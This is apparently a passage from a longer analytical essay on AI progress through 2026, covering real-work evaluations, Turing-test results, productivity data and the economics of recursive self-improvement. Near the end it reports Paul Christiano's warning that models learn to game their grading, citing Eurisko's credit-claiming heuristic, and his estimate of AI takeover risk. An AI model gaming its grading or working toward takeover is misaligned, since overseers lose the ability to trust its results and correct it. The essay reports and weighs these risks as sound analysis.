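Several groups tested those other subjects in the autumn of 2026. Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own staff's work and graded the results by hand. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any task. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempt and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a serious defect in a system meant to check its own work. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

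GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie on Epoch's own index, but Astra averaged 65 per cent on the real work and Fable 82. If two models with about the same index score can differ that much on real work, growth on the index is a weaker guide to growth in useful ability than its smooth line suggests. The sample is small, and one research group's habits may not be typical.

METR found something similar when it added tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. But Opus 5.5 was rated "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

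The companies' own records show that AI agents do much worse on ordinary work than on laboratory tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts its agents' success on employees' tasks of two to four hours at 46 per cent in October, up from 23 per cent in March. By METR's definition that is a horizon of roughly three hours, while the best public models reached 27 hours on METR's tasks. Naam, who requires 80 per cent success, finds horizons of about nine minutes at Google and sixteen at OpenAI, and he finds that the gap with the forecasts is widening. But employees change what they delegate as models improve, so a stronger model that gets harder assignments can appear not to have improved. METR's tasks avoid this problem because they are fixed in advance, but people write them to be markable, which can make models look more capable than they are at ordinary work.

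### The Turing test

Kurzweil's forecast that a machine would pass the Turing test in 2029, or 2031 at the latest, can be checked, and he could not adjust it afterwards. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, ran controlled versions of the test. In 2024 they found that people who chatted with GPT-4 for five minutes took it for a human 54 per cent of the time. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) they used Turing's stricter arrangement, in which each judge talked for five minutes with a person and a machine at once and had to decide which was which.

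| Machine | Judges chose it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to play a particular character | 73% |
| LLaMa 3.1, told to play a particular character | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, without a character | 36% |
| ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 21% |

Judges picked GPT-4.5 over the human almost three times in four, so by this version of the test Kurzweil's prediction came true four years early. The result doesn't settle his bet with Kapor, whose judges spend 24 times as long with each candidate.

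The forecast held up better than the theory behind it, since GPT-4.5's software did not come from brain scans. The test was also a poorer sign of general intelligence than Turing or Kurzweil had hoped. GPT-4.5's score fell from 73 per cent to 36 per cent without a character to play, and the sixty-year-old program ELIZA did slightly better than GPT-4o, which is far more capable. The test seems to measure how well a machine imitates casual chat, and Lanier's old complaint that people make computers look clever by lowering their standards still has some merit.

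### The economy in 2026

Nordhaus's threshold for an economic singularity is growth of 20 per cent a year, at which output doubles in under four years. American output grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026 (Axios, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*), which would double it in about sixteen years. This is fast for a rich country, but quarterly figures often jump, and the government's upward revision partly reflected business investment fuelled by data centre construction. Spending on AI raises output during construction, whether or not the AI later makes anyone more productive.

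Output per hour of work is a better indicator of any effect of AI itself. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* that it was 2.1 per cent higher than a year earlier. That growth rate was at the low end of its range over the past two years and close to the American average since the 1940s, even though more than a billion people were using AI by then.

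One of Nordhaus's symptoms, the shift of income from workers to the owners of capital, has strengthened. The International Business Times (2026), in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy*, reports that pay and benefits made up 49.6 per cent of national income in the third quarter. That puts 2026 on course to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which their share is below half. The shift began long before AI was in wide use, so it is weak evidence about AI.

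### Two readings of the gap

By late 2026, measures consistently showed very rapid growth on tasks that a program can mark, slower and patchier gains on tasks that need judgement, and almost nothing unusual in productivity. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept this pattern as real. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what models can do. They see a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable and on open-ended tasks. They take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but do not assume that this ends in superintelligence. They want governments to reform institutions and prepare society for shocks.

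Four days earlier, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, had argued nearly the opposite. She wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the doubled pace at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. On that view, how quickly offices and hospitals adopt AI matters little, because the decisive changes would happen inside a few companies before the rest of the economy had adjusted, and productivity figures would give almost no warning. People who agree with her can also point out that models are improving at open-ended tasks, though from a low base, so what Kapoor and his colleagues call a chasm may be a delay of a year or two.

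The disagreement depends on how much AI research a program can grade. The fast curves are the relevant evidence if nearly all of it can be graded this way, but if the hard part is choosing which experiment to run, the relevant evidence is Epoch's six models, which recycled ideas and favored their first attempts. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that opinion has moved quickly among people who worry about AI takeover, and that some who used to doubt them have partly come round. It also quotes Cotra as wanting far more concrete evidence, which a redacted report can't supply.

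### Kurzweil's dates

In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept his predictions of human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045. If the 27-hour horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months for the 37 months from November 2026 to the end of 2029, it would pass 33,000 hours, or nearly seventeen years of full-time work. At the old seven-month rate, it would reach about 1,050 hours, or half a year's work. Both figures assume that a trend measured on software tasks that can be scored holds for three more years, and reaching either would not show that a system can do most of what people do.

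For twenty years critics attacked Kurzweil's dates as far too early. By the end of 2026, some of the people who study AI most closely had begun to think they were too late. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, quoted in Mother Jones, now expects an intelligence explosion in 2027. Kurzweil leaves sixteen years between human-level AI and the singularity because he is extrapolating from steady exponential growth in computing. Kokotajlo and Cotra expect AI systems to determine the pace of progress, which could shorten the interval to months.

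## 2010–2026: whether AI speeds up its own improvement

Kokotajlo and Cotra expect AI systems to set the pace of AI research. This brings back an assumption that Good took for granted in 1965, that each improved machine finds the next improvement about as easily as the last. The philosopher David Chalmers stated this assumption explicitly in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010) and called it the proportionality thesis. It holds that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligence. Suppose people build a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than themselves. If the thesis holds, that machine can build one 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, and the 73rd machine in the series is about a thousand times as intelligent as the people who built the first.

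The thesis specifies how much each generation improves, but not how long a generation takes. At one generation a year, the thousandfold gain takes 73 years, so a sudden explosion also requires generations to get shorter, as Ord describes. Chalmers thought denying the thesis was perhaps the most promising way to resist the argument. When he answered 26 commentaries in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), he was mildly disappointed that none had concentrated on the thesis.

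Chalmers supported it only briefly, arguing that Alan Turing's design ability exceeded an average person's by a fairly small margin, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing of importance. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024) examined this argument with the care Chalmers had wanted. The example comes from the very start of computing, when nobody had yet made the easy discoveries, so it can't show that high returns last through many generations. It also treats intelligence and design ability as the same thing. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer.

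### Thorstad's wider case

Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence. He doubts that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate through several powers of ten, and he thinks so strong a claim needs strong evidence. Ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research, after inflation, and in the 2000s fewer than one. A single bottleneck can also slow a whole process. If engineers speed up nine-tenths of a program's work without limit but cannot speed up the rest, the program runs at most ten times as fast. Chips face physical limits such as heat, and their transistors are only about ten atoms across. Exponential growth in computing has also produced only roughly linear gains in performance, as Thompson and colleagues found for chess. Transistor counts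 rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and Thorstad doubts that anyone would call computers 33 million times as intelligent as they were in 1972.

Thorstad applied the same doubts to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* calculates how fast a system improves by dividing the effort put into improving it by its "recalcitrance", the effort each unit of improvement takes. Bostrom's explosive case assumes that recalcitrance is inversely proportional to intelligence. Intelligence then doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite after 18. In Ord's terms, this sets β to zero, so each proportional gain is no harder to find than the last. Bostrom supported the assumption by supposing that computers had doubled in capacity every eighteen months under roughly constant effort. Thorstad answered that the effort had grown eighteen-fold and that capacity is not the same as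 intelligence.

Falling research productivity is weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion than Thorstad suggests, because Bloom and colleagues' figures imply that Moore's law would have sped up if the research workforce had grown as fast as chip density. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) accept that ideas get harder to find and that returns must fall to zero near some physical limit. They see no good reason to put that limit just above human ability, since humans are only the first species clever enough to do science. Bottlenecks are a stronger objection, because a larger workforce does not remove them.

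### The arithmetic of doublings

Economists reduce the dispute to one number, r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Efficiency means how many copies of an AI researcher a fixed stock of chips can run. Eth and Davidson ask what happens if AI does all the research and nobody adds any chips.

Doubling efficiency once takes 1/r doublings of cumulative effort, so total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore costs 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before. But each doubling also leaves twice as many AI researchers at work. If returns to parallel effort are constant, so that twice the researchers do twice the work, effort accumulates twice as fast. Dividing the extra cost by the extra speed gives the time each doubling takes, relative to the last:

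2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

At r = 2, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months, the next three take 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months, and the infinite series adds up to 12 / (1 − 0.707), or about 41 months. At r = 1, every doubling takes 12 months. At r = 0.5, each takes twice as long as the last, so progress keeps slowing.

| r | Each doubling takes, relative to the last | Ten doublings (about a thousandfold) | Endless doublings |
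|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1,023 years | never |
| 0.83 | 1.15 | 20.6 years | never |
| 1 | 1.00 | 10 years | never |
| 1.07 | 0.96 | 8.2 years | 22.6 years |
| 2 | 0.71 | 3.3 years | 3.4 years |

Since r is λ divided by β, r exceeds 1 when λ exceeds β, which is Ord's condition. If researchers duplicate one another's work, λ is below 1 and the factor becomes 2^(λ(1/r − 1)). If r is still 2 but λ is 0.5, the endless series takes 75 months instead of 41.

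Close to the threshold, the difference between an explosion and a fizzle matters less than it sounds. At r = 1.07, progress is technically explosive, but a thousandfold gain arrives less than two years earlier than under exponential growth. A fizzle can also start fast. Eth and Davidson suppose that the first doubling after full automation takes a month, because so many AI systems would be doing research. Even at r = 0.7, efficiency then rises about thirtyfold within a year before growth slows.

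### Published estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers measure how many rating points each change adds. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* converted those points into equivalent computing time and measured effort by the number of tests the developers ran. For four other kinds of software, Epoch had only an average rate of improvement and a count of the people who published on the subject.

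*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares two recent growth rates in AI research itself. The computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance has fallen about 2.5-fold a year, while staff at leading laboratories has grown about 2.4-fold a year. The ratio of the logarithms of these two factors is 1.07.

| Field | Central estimate of r | Range | Source |
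|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Epoch AI |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | | Eth and Davidson, from Epoch's work |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | Eth and Davidson, from Epoch's work |
| Logic-puzzle solvers | 3.5 | | Eth and Davidson, from Epoch's work |
| Current AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Tadepalli |
| Whole US economy | 0.25–0.32 | | Epoch AI |

Eth and Davidson's best guess for AI software was 1 to 4, because most estimates count only cheaper versions of old abilities and leave out new ones. Epoch AI did not consider the data strong evidence for a singularity through software alone. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill also found estimates on both sides of 1 and thought the underlying measures were very imperfect.

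The imperfections are large enough to reverse the answer. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates of efficiency growth from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, depending on the scale of the models and on what the researchers count. With Tadepalli's figure for staff, the lowest estimate gives an r of 0.47 and the highest gives 2.7. The result also depends on how effort is measured. Using the total stock of chips, which grew about 3.3-fold a year, instead of staff lowers Tadepalli's r from 1.07 to 0.77.

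### What narrow AI could show about r

Estimating r from the narrow systems of 1956 to 2006 would require data over time on how much programs improved on the same hardware and how much work people put into them. A list of successes contains neither. Chess has ratings, and experiments on equal machines separate the programs' share of the improvement from the hardware's, but nobody recorded programmers' hours across those decades. Epoch could measure the effort put into Stockfish only because its developers record their tests.

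Eth and Davidson offer a rough estimate of r that covers much of the period. Among many classes of algorithm, the median gain in efficiency on large problems was 28 per cent a year. Programming jobs and computing degrees in the United States grew by about 7 per cent a year from 1970 to 2014. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 4, which they advise treating with particular caution. Close to half the classes barely improved, so the answer depends on which algorithms matter for AI. Still, an observer who made this calculation in 2006 would have found some support for the view that software research yields more than research in general.

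That r would have been for human programmers, however. The runaway arithmetic applies only if the improved program does the research, and a chess program that searches twice as fast is no better at writing chess programs. Lenat's Eurisko was the main attempt to have the improved program do the research, but it still depended on Lenat's judgement. Hall hoped that a community of machines could improve itself as the scientific community has. At the whole-economy r of 0.25, if such a community grew only through its own discoveries, each doubling of its numbers would take eight times as long as the one before. Human science avoided this slowdown because the number of scientists kept growing for other reasons.

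### Computing power as a bottleneck

All these estimates come from years in which researchers had more and more computers to experiment on. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tested how far researchers' thinking can replace experiments in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on four leading AI firms from 2014 to 2024. In their main model, labour and computing power substitute for each other easily, so many AI researchers could speed up progress on fixed hardware. When they allowed for the rising cost of experiments on the largest models, the two became strict complements, meaning that extra researchers add almost nothing without extra computers. The same data therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether progress needs experiments at full scale.

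Eth and Davidson reply that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and that small experiments can stand in for large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. Training runs take months, but developers could use a thirtyfold gain in efficiency to train a system ten times as large in a third of the time. Even so, to account for fixed hardware, Eth and Davidson lower their best guess for r to between 0.5 and 2, a range that includes the threshold.

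Tadepalli raises a different bottleneck. A single r treats quantity as a substitute for quality, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could out-research Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore adds the share of research tasks, α, that AI can do at all. If people must do the rest, total research can exceed what people manage alone by at most this factor:

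(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

Here σ measures how easily extra work on some tasks makes up for a shortage on others. With α at 90 per cent, the ceiling is ten if σ is zero, which is Thorstad's figure, and about 370 if σ is 0.61, the value Tadepalli prefers. So the bottleneck is real, but how much it matters depends on σ, and economists have mostly taken its value from studies of other industries.

An explosion then requires both efficiency and the share of tasks that AI can do to grow fast enough. Tadepalli estimated the growth of that share from METR's time horizons and found it fast enough, with each doubling of the horizon automating about 60 per cent of the remaining human work. When he drew his inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times, an explosion followed in 49 per cent of cases, though he warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion. His model also leaves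 out the computing needed for experiments and training, and it assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its horizon. Since METR measures horizons largely on tasks that a program can grade, his estimate for the share of tasks is probably too high.

Cunningham and colleagues studied how AI was contributing to its own improvement in 2026. They calculate that self-sustaining acceleration requires each extra point on Epoch's capability index to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15 per cent. Engineers' reported speed-ups imply a gain of about 9 per cent per point since coding agents arrived, though the figure seems to be rising. Cunningham and colleagues also explain how a real acceleration could stop. If training depends on two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI makes one of them need almost none, overall efficiency doubles and then stalls until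 somebody improves the other.

### What the laboratories report

Interest in the subject rose steeply in 2026. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) found 173 preprints with "recursive self-improvement" in the title or abstract by 17 October, 153 of them from 2026. The count doesn't show that AI speeds up AI research, and most of the evidence that it does comes from the companies that build AI.

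Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the fullest public figures. Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that the company merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Engineers merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, after four years without change. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the code count almost certainly overstates the gain, and that the true gain in March was somewhat less than fourfold.

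The amount of code written is a poor measure of research. METR (2026) points out that AI may write twice as many lines for the same function, and that much of the new code may be worth only 5 to 20 per cent as much as ordinary code. Anthropic put the overall speed-up of its research and development "well short of" double. Analysts disagree about how much faster researchers would have to work to double overall progress. METR guesses 3.5 times, Redwood Research guesses five times in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, and Anthropic estimated roughly forty times. If the relation is a simple power law, each doubling of researchers' speed adds 47 per cent to progress on METR's guess and 14 per cent on Anthropic's estimate. METR's October assessment, which credited AI with most of a near-doubling in the growth of Anthropic's capability index, fits the lower thresholds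 much better.

Writing code is also only one step in building an AI system. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot check code as quickly as Claude writes it. Claude already reviews proposed changes to the company's code, and a retrospective test found that these reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Anthropic's chatbot website.

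### Research judgement

AI has progressed fastest on tasks where people set the goal and a program can score the result. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up code that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about a 52-fold speedup in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup.

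Longer research projects follow the same pattern. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which agents tried to find out whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two researchers had closed 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's results and the best possible ones. The agents closed 97 per cent, using about $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and the scoring, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

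Choosing what to try next is a different skill, and Anthropic grants that people are still better at judging which problems matter and which results to trust. It tested its models on 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong path, asking each model for a better next step. Its best model beat the researcher's choice 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. Because the test used only moments when the researcher had chosen badly, and another copy of Claude judged the answers, these percentages show little about how models compare with people on an ordinary day. The increase is still informative, since every model faced the same moments.

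Anthropic argues that judgement may matter less than it seems, because breakthroughs are years apart and most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, the automated part makes up most of research. *From AGI to ASI* raises the possibility that self-improvement will instead stall because evaluation of the results cannot be scaled up fast enough without losing quality.

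### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, so they learn to game the grading. Eurisko's credit-claiming heuristic was a small early example. The danger is greater if models do AI research, because they would then help train and grade their successors.

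Two years earlier, Thorstad had answered such warnings by arguing that the case for a takeover depends on a sudden intelligence explosion. Without one, rival companies and governments have time to catch up and respond, and anyone giving the warning has to show in detail how less powerful machines could overcome them. This challenges Christiano's three-year timeline more than his diagnosis, since models can learn to game their grading however fast AI improves.

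Suppose, in the r model, that AI took over all of AI research at once, on fixed hardware, and that the first doubling of efficiency took six months, which is Eth and Davidson's estimate of the pace in 2025. In three years efficiency would rise sevenfold at r = 0.5 and about 110-fold at r = 1.07. At r = 2 the model would produce infinitely many doublings within 20 months. New chips would add to these gains, while any research that still needed people would reduce them.
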